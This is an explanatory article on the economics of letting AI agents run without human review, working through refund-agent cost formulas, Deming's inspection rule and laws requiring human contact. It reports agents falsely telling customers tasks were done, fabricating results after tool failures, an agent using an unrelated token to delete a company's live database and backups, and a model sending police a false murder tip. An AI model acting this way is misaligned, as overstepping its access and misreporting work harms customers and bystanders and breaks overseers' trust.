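# When an AI agent is reliable enough to run unsupervised

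## What it means to run an agent unsupervised

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, look up an order, run code or send an email. An agent runs unsupervised when no person looks at the run before or while its result takes effect. The company that deploys the agent saves the time people used to spend on the task, but takes on the mistakes a person would have stopped.

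Researchers have not agreed on one definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses a working definition close to the one above, an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. A chatbot, by contrast, only answers questions. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, AI models were broadly available only as chatbots until a couple of years ago. A chatbot that misstates a shop's refund policy gives someone bad information they may not act on, while an agent that misreads the policy may already have issued a refund.

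### A refund from message to payment

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. An agent with access to the shop's systems looks up the order and checks that the customer placed it. It fetches the refund policy and works out whether a cracked kettle reported nineteen days after delivery qualifies, and how much to refund. Then it issues the payment, sends the customer a confirmation and closes the ticket.

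Each of those decisions or actions is a step. The whole attempt, from the message to the closed ticket, is a run. If the shop gave the same message to the same agent again, that would be another run of the same task, which might go differently because the output of these models varies.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, sketches a test for an agent that handles refunds. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. The test also checks the shop's records for a processed refund and a resolved ticket. The guide distinguishes the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends, from the transcript, which is the record of everything the agent did and wrote. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

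An agent's success rate is the share of its runs that end with the correct outcome. When a customer asks for a refund that the policy does not allow, the run succeeds only if the agent refuses, even if paying would please the customer. According to the same guide, testing an agent means testing the model together with the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. A shop that swaps the model or rewrites its payment tool therefore has a different agent, and the old success rate may no longer hold.

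### Four ways to get the task done

The shop can leave the refund to a person, who reads the message, looks up the order and pays. Using an agent makes sense only if it works better than this.

A company can have the agent do the work and a person check every result before it takes effect. In this reviewed operation, the agent prepares a customer's refund for a kettle, for example, and an employee checks the order, the policy and the amount before releasing the payment. The employee spends less time on each refund, but still some, and some wrong refunds get through.

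An agent can also handle most requests itself and pass certain ones to a person, which is called escalation. A shop might have its agent escalate every refund above $100, for example, or every customer who disputes a refusal. No person reviews the requests that stay with the agent, so it is running unsupervised on those, and its success rate on them is the one that matters.

Finally, the agent can do the whole job alone. It is still working alone if an employee audits a sample of last week's refunds, because the payments have already gone out. The audit helps the shop learn how the agent is doing.

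Engineers have graded machines in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when a risky action needs permission, which is roughly escalation, and an observer can do little more than watch. The scale measures how involved the user is during the work. For a decision about costs, it matters more whether anyone sees the result in time to stop it.

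Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a much weaker one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. A business that buys a better model therefore still has to decide whether to stop checking the model's work, and it can decide differently for different tasks.

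People still supervise most of what agents do, at least in the data that one developer can see. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API and estimated that 73% came from agents with a human in the loop. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving each step becomes impractical. Claude classified each action separately, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, so the true share may be higher. However, having a human in the loop does not mean that someone checked every result.

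Supervision also changes form as people get used to an agent. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Someone who approves nothing in advance but watches the agent and steps in is still supervising it. The agent is running unsupervised once that person stops watching, even if its settings haven't changed.

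### Why an average success rate cannot settle the choice

A person can correct or throw away the work of an agent that assists them, but an agent that replaces them produces the final result. In the Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether it assists or replaces a person. In their example, an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, but nobody can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong. They think people may find such an agent useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a system that works alone. They point to programming assistants, which spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers looked at the code before using it.

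Having a person check an agent's work reduces the number of errors that take effect, even though the agent itself is no more accurate. An agent with a 90% success rate will get about a hundred out of a thousand refund requests wrong. If it works alone, all hundred errors take effect. If an employee checks each decision and catches four errors in five, only about twenty take effect.

A 90% success rate can still be high enough for some tasks. Suppose the agent only sorts incoming messages by topic, and moving a misfiled message takes someone ten seconds. The agent may then be well worth running unsupervised, even if it is wrong one time in ten. The same error rate is probably too high for refunds and almost certainly too high for payroll. Whether 90% is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake does and how often the employee who used to do the job made mistakes.

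Two agents with the same success rate on the same task can need different supervision. One refund agent might fail on every order paid partly with a gift card, a tenth of the total, and get the rest right. The shop can send gift-card orders to an employee and let the agent handle the others. If another agent also fails on a tenth of requests, but on different ones each time, the shop has no such rule to use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that targeted repairs and guardrails are possible when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when its failures are scattered. They describe an airline's agent that, given the same refund request five times under the same conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. Besides giving wrong answers, such an agent treats customers with identical claims differently, which can damage the airline's reputation and perhaps lead to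 a lawsuit.

One objection is that these problems will disappear as models improve, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic but think it holds only when accuracy is perfect, and that current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks. Today the objection has some merit for easy, narrow tasks, where an agent may be close enough to perfect that the pattern of its few failures hardly matters, but much less for tasks where a single failure would do serious damage.

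### Failures that show and failures that do not

A success rate also counts all failures the same, whether or not anyone notices them. In a visible failure, the agent stops, reports that it cannot finish or hands the case over, and the shop pays an employee to do the job. In a silent error, the agent produces a wrong result that looks finished, and nothing flags it at the time. For example, the agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when no refund exists.

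Silent errors are common enough to matter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, and looked at what each agent told the customer in the runs that failed. In the retail part, agents failed in 895 of 4,029 runs. The agent said it had done the job in 47% of those failures and admitted it had not in 28%; the rest were unclear. Roughly one retail run in ten therefore ended in a false report of success. The models were of the Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 generation, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the failure rate is dated. The share of failures reported as successes is more instructive, and it ranged from 13% to 89% across models.

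The share of failures that were silent also depended on the setting. In the telecom part of the same test, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the fix had worked, only 3% of failures were silent. Advani suggests that independent verification may suppress silent failures, but notes that one such setting isn't enough to establish the cause. If so, a failed refund could go unnoticed for longer than a failed phone repair. A customer whose phone still has no signal will say so within a minute, but one waiting for a refund may not look at a bank statement for weeks.

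Broken tools are another source of silent errors. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes an experiment with deliberately broken tools. In between 6% and 26% of the affected runs, the agent confidently gave an answer it had never obtained. Usually it had accepted the faulty data as soon as it received it, without noticing anything wrong. If the agent had reported that the data was unavailable, someone could have recovered the task.

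Irreversible actions are a separate problem because nobody can undo them, even if someone notices the mistake at once. The shop can perhaps recover a payment to the wrong account, with effort, but it cannot unsend an email. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it studied were irreversible, but a run contains many calls, and the irreversible one may well be the last.

### The costs to compare

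The bill for the model is the easiest cost to see, but it is often a poor guide to the total. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) lists the other costs in software development: repeated attempts, tool calls, automated tests, reviewers' attention, rework, and incidents caused by bad changes that weren't caught. Most of these also apply to refunds. The table gives the quantities needed for a decision, using made-up round figures for the shop to keep the arithmetic easy.

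| Quantity | What it covers | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The share of runs that end with the task done correctly | Unknown until the shop tests the agent |
| Run cost | One run of the agent | $1 |
| Human cost | A person doing the task | $20 |
| Human error rate | How often that person gets it wrong | 2% |
| Review cost | A person checking one result | $4 |
| Catch rate | The share of errors the check finds | 80% |
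| Repair cost | Putting right an error caught before it takes effect | $20 |
| Error cost | The average total loss from an error that takes effect, including later cleanup | $200 |

The same mistake can lead to a repair cost or an error cost, depending on whether the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer notices that the agent has picked the wrong order, an employee redoes the refund, and the shop loses $20. If nobody notices, the shop may lose a payment, field two angry phone calls, spend an hour of the accounts department's time and lose the customer. Most errors will cost less than $200, but a few will cost far more.

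Some of that loss falls on people other than the shop. A customer who is wrongly refused $60 and never complains loses that money, while the shop's accounts show a saving. The $60 belongs in the error cost because the costs and benefits considered here include those to people affected by the agent's errors, as well as to whoever deploys it. A company that counts only its own losses will judge unsupervised operation worthwhile sooner than it should.

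### Where the law or ethics requires a person

Some laws require businesses to give customers access to a person, regardless of the calculated costs and benefits of running an agent unsupervised. California's AB 1609, which became law on September 28, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm FKKS, their websites must let customers ask for a human agent during regular business hours, and the businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Restaurant Dive reported that another California law requires food delivery platforms to connect customers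 promptly with a person when automation cannot solve their problem.

Both laws let a company use an agent to pay refunds without review, but they require it to have a person available. Under AB 1609, a customer's request is enough to bring that person in, even if the agent could have handled the case correctly for a dollar.

Some ethical objections go further. Feng and colleagues cite researchers who hold that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents at all. A shop might also decide, even if no law requires it, that it owes every customer who appeals against a refusal a hearing by a person. Anyone who accepts a duty like this has to provide staff for it first, and can then compare the costs of the arrangements that meet it.

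## Calculating the break-even success rate

The shop pays some costs on every refund, such as an employee's wages or the fee for running the model, and others only when something goes wrong. The expected cost of a refund is the sum of the costs paid every time, plus each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Over thousands of refunds, the average cost per refund should be close to the expected cost. A break-even success rate is the success rate above which one way of working has a lower expected cost than another.

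### Three expected costs

A person costs h per refund and gets a share e of refunds wrong. Each mistake costs L on average, so the expected cost per refund is h + eL. For the shop, that is $20 plus 2% of $200, or $24. Leaving out the $4 for mistakes would make the agent look worse than it is.

An unsupervised agent costs *a* per run. If its success rate is *p*, a share 1 − *p* of its runs fail, and every failure takes effect, causing a loss of *L*. The expected cost per run is therefore *a* + (1 − *p*)*L*.

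A reviewed agent costs *a* for the run and *r* for the check. When a run fails, the reviewer notices with probability *d*, and an employee corrects the mistake at a cost of *f*. Otherwise the mistake takes effect and costs *L*. In the refund example, the reviewer catches four in five failures, which cost $20 each to correct, and misses one in five, which costs $200. A failure therefore costs $56 on average, compared with $200 without review.

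| Way of working | Expected cost per task | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | h + eL | $24 |
| Reviewed agent | a + r + (1 − p)[df + (1 − d)L] | $5 + (1 − p) × $56 |
| Unsupervised agent | a + (1 − p)L | $1 + (1 − p) × $200 |

Bhati uses the term "verification tax" for both the costs of checking an agent's code and the cost of failures that escape the check. The formulas require separate figures for these costs because the shop pays them under different conditions. It pays for the reviewer's time on every run, for rework only when the check finds a problem, and for escaped failures only when the check misses one.

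*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) compares the same three ways of working in a mathematical model, under the names manual work, verified delegation and pure delegation. In that model, a worker who spots an AI error redoes the whole task by hand and may also get it wrong. The refund formulas instead assume that repairs always succeed. If 2% of repairs failed, the average repair would cost $24 instead of $20, which would hardly change any of the results below.

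### When a reviewed agent beats a person

A reviewed agent is cheaper than a person when its failure rate is low enough:

1 − p < (h + eL − a − r) / (df + (1 − d)L)

The numerator is what the shop would save per refund if the agent never failed, which is $24 − $5 = $19. The denominator is the average cost of a failure under review, which is $56. The shop therefore breaks even when the agent fails on 19/56 of refunds, or about 34%. A reviewed agent costs less than a person once its success rate passes about 66%.

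In this example, an agent that gets a third of its refunds wrong roughly breaks even, because checking a refund costs a fifth as much as doing one. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on using AI in regulated firms, treats the cost of checking relative to the cost of the work as the main question. When checking is much cheaper than producing the result, as in copying fields out of documents, a tool saves money even if someone reviews everything. That is not true of work that depends on judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding.

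In the refund example, if a check costs more than about $16.56 and the other figures stay the same, a reviewed agent is not the cheapest choice at any success rate. Suppose the disputes are so complicated that the reviewer has to reread the whole correspondence, and a check costs $18 instead of $4. A person is then cheapest up to a success rate of 88.5%, and the agent working alone is cheapest above that.

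A cheap check can fail the same test if it catches too few errors. To illustrate how real data could be used in their model, Huang and colleagues estimated one clinician's catch rate from 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician's diagnoses fully matched the experts' in 44.7% of cases without AI and 39.5% with it, while the AI's own diagnoses matched in 36.8%. They inferred that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The sample is tiny and the standard was strict (all 14 findings had to match), but 9% is far below the 80% assumed for the shop. At the shop's prices, a reviewer has to catch at least 19% of errors for there to be any success rate at which reviewed operation is the cheapest choice.

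### When dropping the review pays

A reviewed refund costs at least $5, however good the agent gets, because the shop pays for the run and the check every time. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, includes a similar minimum, in time rather than money, when it estimates how much time a model saves. It assumes that an expert reviews the model's draft and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough.

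*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how researchers measure the time AI saves, examines GPT-5's announced hundredfold speedup, which counted only the model's own time. With one attempt, a review and a full redo of each failed draft included, the speedup was 1.12 times. A newer model would fail less often, but the review alone takes 27% of the time the expert would need to do the task unaided, so even a perfect model that answered instantly could make this workflow only about 3.7 times faster unless reviewing got faster.

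The only way under the floor is to stop checking. Dropping the review saves r on every task. In exchange, the shop gives up the errors the reviewer would have caught, each of which would have cost f to repair and now costs L. On average the check is worth (1 − p) × d × (L − f) per task, so dropping it pays when

1 − p < r / (d(L − f))

For a refund, the right-hand side is $4 / (0.8 × $180), or about 2.8%, so the agent should work alone only if its success rate is above 97.2%. Between 66% and 97.2%, the cheapest option is an agent whose work is reviewed.

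| Success rate | Person | Reviewed agent | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $24.00 | $27.40 | $81.00 |
| 80% | $24.00 | $16.20 | $41.00 |
| 90% | $24.00 | $10.60 | $21.00 |
| 95% | $24.00 | $7.80 | $11.00 |
| 99% | $24.00 | $5.56 | $3.00 |

In the row for 90%, a refund costs $21 with an unsupervised agent and $10.60 with a reviewed one. A manager who compares the unsupervised agent only with the employee it replaced, at $24 per refund, may miss this difference and call the project a success. Comparison with a person is the weaker test. In this example, an unsupervised agent costs less than a person from a success rate of 88.5%, almost nine percentage points below the rate at which the reviewer should be removed.

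Whether to drop review depends only on the failure rate, the price and quality of the check, and the costs of errors and repairs. The run cost and the human cost don't affect the decision, because the agent runs with or without review. A cheaper model therefore strengthens the case for using an agent, but not the case for running it unreviewed.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives nearly the same condition for software that reads figures off invoices and bank statements. There, review is worth its cost only if the chance that a figure is correct is below 1 − (error rate after review) − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error). Lonkar does not include a separate repair cost. If repairs were free, both versions would put the shop's threshold at 97.5%.

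Lonkar also points out that for some values review always costs more than it saves, even if the software is always wrong. For the shop, this happens when an error costs less than $25, because a repair costs $20 and a check that catches four errors in five costs another $5 for each one it finds.

At the break-even success rate of 97.2%, a refund costs the shop about $6.56 on average, with or without a review. But dropping the review increases the number of wrong refunds that take effect about fivefold, from about 56 to about 278 out of 10,000. A person processing the same refunds would have got 200 wrong.

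Huang and colleagues find the same kind of jump in their model. Costs change linearly with the share of work a person delegates, so the best choice is normally to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight change in the person's ability can switch it from one to the other. They argue that this could explain why accountability sometimes fails abruptly when an organisation adopts AI.

### How the error cost moves the thresholds

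The cost of an error affects the two break-even rates very differently. The next table changes only L in the shop example. An error cost of $30 might suit small store credits that an employee can easily correct, and $2,000 might suit large business orders.

| Average error cost | Person cheapest | Reviewed agent cheapest | Unsupervised agent cheapest | Unsupervised agent beats a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
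| $30 | Below 29% | 29% to 50% | Above 50% | Above 35% |
| $200 | Below 66% | 66% to 97.2% | Above 97.2% | Above 88.5% |
| $2,000 | Below 87% | 87% to 99.75% | Above 99.75% | Above 97% |

If an error costs $30, an agent that fails almost half the time can work alone, because an error costs only $10 more than a repair and a check costs $4. A shop might still refuse to expose its customers to that many errors, and if angry customers leave, the true cost of an error is higher than $30.

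If an error costs $2,000, the agent needs a reviewer again once it fails on more than one refund in 400. When error costs are large, the tolerable failure rate is almost inversely proportional to the cost, so an error that costs ten times as much requires an agent that fails about a tenth as often.

The threshold for a reviewed agent to beat a person rises much more slowly, and in this example it never goes above 90%, however expensive errors become. At a 90% success rate, the agent fails on 10% of refunds and a reviewer catches four in five of those failures, so 2% are still wrong. A person also gets 2% wrong but costs more than the reviewed agent. When errors are very costly, there is therefore a wide range of success rates at which the shop should use an agent and keep checking it.

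Comparing the agent's success rate with a person's is also a poor guide to whether it can work alone. IDC (2026), a market research firm, lists a resolution rate above the human baseline among its criteria for AI in customer service. The shop's employees are right 98% of the time. When an error costs $200, an agent that matches them can work alone, and the criterion is slightly stricter than necessary. When an error costs $2,000, the same agent costs $41 per refund alone and $13.32 with a reviewer, so the shop should still check its work even though it is as accurate as a person and cheaper.

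### Deming's rule for inspecting parts

Factories faced this choice long before AI agents. A manufacturer can inspect each part it buys on arrival, or send the parts straight to the production line and deal with the bad ones later. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on industrial quality, gave a rule for this choice in *Out of the Crisis*. The manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad part. It should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is above that ratio, and none if the share is below it.

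SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were bad, but the company tested them all, wasting nearly $18 on each television, which had 60 circuits. In the other example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual error rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

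The condition for dropping an agent's reviewer is Deming's rule, adjusted for an inspector who misses some faults. Deming also allowed for the cost of replacing a bad part, which the manufacturer pays whether it finds the part early or late. His repair cost is therefore only the extra cost of finding the fault late, which for an agent is L − f. With a perfect reviewer, the shop's break-even failure rate would be $4/$180, or 2.2%. A reviewer who catches only 80% of errors saves less money, so the rate rises to 2.8%.

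The break-even success rate therefore falls as the reviewer catches fewer errors. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the shop could drop the check at a success rate of 95.6%, because a check that misses half the errors may not be worth $4. The shop should first see whether it can improve the check, since a better one might reduce the total cost more than dropping it would.

Checking a random half of the refunds is never the cheapest policy, because its cost is the average of the costs of checking all of them and checking none. At a 90% success rate, that average is $15.80, compared with $10.60 for checking everything. Partial review can be cheaper than both only if the shop can tell which refunds are more likely to be wrong or would cost more if they were.

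Deming's rule depends on conditions that a company using an agent has to create itself. According to SPC for Excel, the supplier's process must be in statistical control, meaning its defect rate varies only within predictable limits, and the buyer must keep inspecting enough parts to confirm that it is. "No inspection" therefore still includes some inspection. For the same reason, a shop that stops reviewing refunds still needs to audit some of them.

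Papadakis, who supervised work on inspection technology in manufacturing, applied the rule to several cases from industry and found that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. In several of Papadakis's cases, companies had not reached that point after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A company that plans to use a reviewer only until its agent improves may likewise need the reviewer for years.

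The rule also assumes that a test finds every faulty product before it leaves the factory, which limits the damage to the cost of taking the product apart. No such test catches a silent error in a refund. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but says that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess. Most of that cost is damage to the company's reputation, and the later someone detects the defect, the more harm it does. L covers the same kind of damage, so it is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

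### Why no single success rate fits every task

A threshold of 70% might seem to apply. It comes from a 2007 analysis by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon of experiments on people using imperfect automated aids, such as warning systems for pilots. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, they scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, the aid was more likely to hurt performance than improve it.

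Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know how accurate warnings of aircraft conflicts had to be. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect as well as its significance. Their crossover was 65%, close to the original, but the interval now ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, the analysis would have found no crossover.

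Even if the 70% figure were precise, it would not show when an agent can work alone. The experiments compared people with an aid to people without one, and those with the aid saw all the raw information and could overrule the aid. This is closest to testing whether a reviewed agent beats a person. In the refund example, the threshold for that is 66%, which is close to 70% only by coincidence. The two figures are no longer close if an error costs $30 or $2,000, and the experiments put no price on errors or on the aid.

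Trade advice for companies deploying agents sometimes recommends a success rate of 90% to 99% instead. That range is too wide to be very useful, because an agent at 90% fails ten times as often as one at 99%. An unsupervised refund costs $21 at 90% and $3 at 99%. The success rate needed also depends on the cost of an error. An agent far below 90% can work alone if each error costs $30, but an agent at 99% still needs a reviewer if each error costs $2,000.

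Lonkar concludes from the formula that one confidence threshold will not generally suit fields with different errors, reviews and reviewers. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives similar advice without a formula. It recommends deciding whether each kind of action can go ahead on its own, needs a notification or needs approval, based on the action's impact and reversibility. It warns that applying the same oversight to everything delays routine work and lets some dangerous actions through.

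Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *READY or Not* that an 80% success rate is not enough to determine whether an agent is ready to deploy. They say it depends on whether a company can identify the 20% of cases the agent gets wrong and send them to a person, and on what this costs. They tested 16 agent systems on audits of clinical records. To reach the same reliability target, a system that was right 72.8% of the time needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while one that was right 72.5% of the time needed a person to review 29.6%.

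### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat p and L as known, but the shop can only estimate them. Uncertainty about p does not by itself change the expected cost, as long as the estimate is right on average. An agent whose success rate is equally likely to be 95% or 99% has the same expected cost as one whose rate is known to be 97%.

But overestimating the agent can cost far more than underestimating it. If the shop keeps reviewing an agent that doesn't need it, it loses at most the $4 for each check. If it stops reviewing because it believes the agent is 98% reliable, it loses $10.40 per refund on average if the true rate is 90%, and $24.80 if it is 80%. This is a good reason to keep the reviewer while the evidence is limited. Huang and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much to it and get worse results, while those who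 underestimate it do more by hand, which reduces both the gains and the harm.

If the shop is unsure of the error cost L, it can calculate the break-even value of L for a given success rate. Dropping review saves money only if L is below f + r / (d(1 − p)), which is $120 for a refund agent with a 95% success rate and $520 for one with a 99% success rate. The manager then only has to judge whether the average error costs more or less than that amount. This takes less work than pricing errors properly and will often be enough to decide.

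The formulas also assume that missed errors cost as much, on average, as the ones the reviewer catches. Suppose instead that the reviewer mostly catches obvious mistakes that would have cost $100 each and misses subtle ones that cost $600. The average is still $200, but the check prevents much less damage, and the shop could drop it once the agent's success rate reached about 94%. That wouldn't mean the agent was safe, because the reviewer was already missing the $600 errors. The shop may need a different kind of check to find them.

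One enormous loss can also produce the same expected cost as many small ones. An average error cost of $200 could mean that every error costs about $200, or that 999 errors in a thousand cost $50 each and the remaining one costs about $150,000. A large retailer can absorb either, but a small shop might not survive the $150,000 loss, and would be sensible to pay for more review than the formula calls for. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional limit on risk. For example, a company can cap the chance of a specified disaster or the average loss in its worst cases, then choose the cheapest arrangement within that limit. The formulas also omit the cost of building the agent, which a shop with few refunds may never recover.

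The $200 includes what customers lose. If that is $80, the shop loses the other $120, and a shop that counts only its own losses will drop the review at a success rate of 95% instead of 97.2%. At 96%, dropping the review saves the shop 80 cents per refund but costs its customers $2.56.

A similar conflict can arise inside the company. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the worker bears the effort of checking but only part of the loss from a mistake. A worker who is bad at checking may therefore rationally pass on the AI's output unchecked, even when this leaves the employer worse off than without AI. Better AI can make this more likely. Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding workers for checking that the employer can observe, which in their model leads more of them to check and reduces the damage.

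*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this kind of pressure will grow across the economy. Automation keeps getting cheaper, while checking gets more expensive because it needs scarce experts and feedback on long tasks arrives slowly. The predicted result is that companies deploy agents without verification and let hidden risks build up. In the refund example, cheaper runs would not change the threshold for dropping review, but more expensive checks would. If a check cost $12 instead of $4, the shop would save money by dropping review once the agent's success rate passed about 92%. At that threshold, more than 800 wrong refunds in every 10,000 would take effect.

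## Putting a price on errors and cleanup

The shop assumed that a wrong refund costs $200 on average. It can replace that assumption with an estimate, starting from its own records. Employees get 2% of refunds wrong, so 10,000 past refunds should contain about 200 errors, and the accounts department will know what some of them cost. An agent's errors will differ somewhat, since an agent stuck in a loop might pay the same customer forty times in one morning, where a tired employee might pay twice. But past errors still show what an ordinary mistake involves, which is usually more than the refund itself.

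### What goes into the error cost

An error that takes effect usually causes a direct loss, such as a payment to the wrong person. It may also do damage that grows until someone notices, as when the agent saves the wrong bank details and later refunds go to the same account. Employees then spend time putting things right. Finally, the error can harm customers or other people, and some of those customers will stop trusting the shop. The average error cost is the sum of these averages:

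L = direct loss + (daily damage × days until someone notices) + repair labour + harm to others and lost trust

The split below is made up, like the $200 itself.

| Part of the cost | Refund example | If the shop can undo the error | If nobody notices for weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | $60 | Falls towards zero | Money becomes harder to recover |
| Damage that grows until someone notices | $20 (ten days at $2) | Stops growing, but past damage may remain | Rises every day |
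| Repair labour | $40 | Usually falls, though undoing takes time | Rises, because there is more to trace |
| Harm to others and lost trust | $80 | Falls only partly | Usually rises |

If the shop could recall every mistaken payment, the direct loss would disappear and L would fall to $140. The success rate at which the shop can drop its review would then fall from 97.2% to 95.8%. If errors went unnoticed for 60 days instead of ten, the added daily damage alone would raise L to $300 and the threshold to 98.2%. In practice the other parts of L would grow too, because the person who received the money may have spent it and an employee would have to work out what happened two months ago.

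Repairing an error that the reviewer catches costs $20. Once a refund has gone out, the repair labour costs $40, because someone also has to trace the payment, contact the bank and answer the customer.

Some damage is easy to count twice. If the agent misreads a new policy and gets 40 refunds wrong, its success rate already reflects all 40 failures. The shop should price each failure once and leave the 39 after the first out of the daily damage.

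### The deleted database at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. To do so, it used a token it had found in an unrelated file, a key that lets software give commands to Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

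People noticed the failure quickly. Crane told IBM's news site that texts started arriving as systems went down (Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*). The damage grew because recovery was slow. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, puts the outage at more than 30 hours. On the Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He expected reconciling the billing records to take weeks.

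Crane announced on Monday, April 27, that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The direct loss was therefore close to zero, but the emergency work and the lost Saturday had already happened. Most of the cost was repair labour and harm to others, including rental firms that had never chosen to use an agent.

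Railway had usable copies of the data all along. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps disaster backups at another site, but that the agent's command made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane wrote that after 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS therefore had to act as if the data was gone. A company estimating the cost of a deletion should consider how soon it can count on having the data back, because a backup does little for customers who need the data before anyone can find it.

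Crane put no dollar figure on the incident, and much of the detail comes from him, an injured party who had already contacted lawyers. One incident also can't show how often such things happen. It is more useful for checking a company's list of possible costs, because a manager estimating the cost of errors in "a routine task in staging" would probably not have included stranded car renters.

### Errors that nobody notices for months

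On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a site where the police collect information on unsolved homicides, and the model filled in a form there as if it might know something about the murder.

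CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic told them. They searched the site's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam, so nobody had forwarded it to them. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

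The case appeared alongside several others that week. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, or accessed data that required a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems right about the direct loss from the false tip. But the tip did little harm because it ended up in spam, which Anthropic did not control. If it had gone through, detectives might have spent days on it, and a grieving family might have heard about a new lead.

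It is better to price a near miss like this one at the harm the error would have done, multiplied by the chance that the safeguard fails next time. A company that counts only what actually happened would price it at almost nothing. Suppose a false tip that reached detectives would waste $5,000 of their time, and one such tip in ten gets past the spam filter. The right figure is then $500, not counting any harm to the family.

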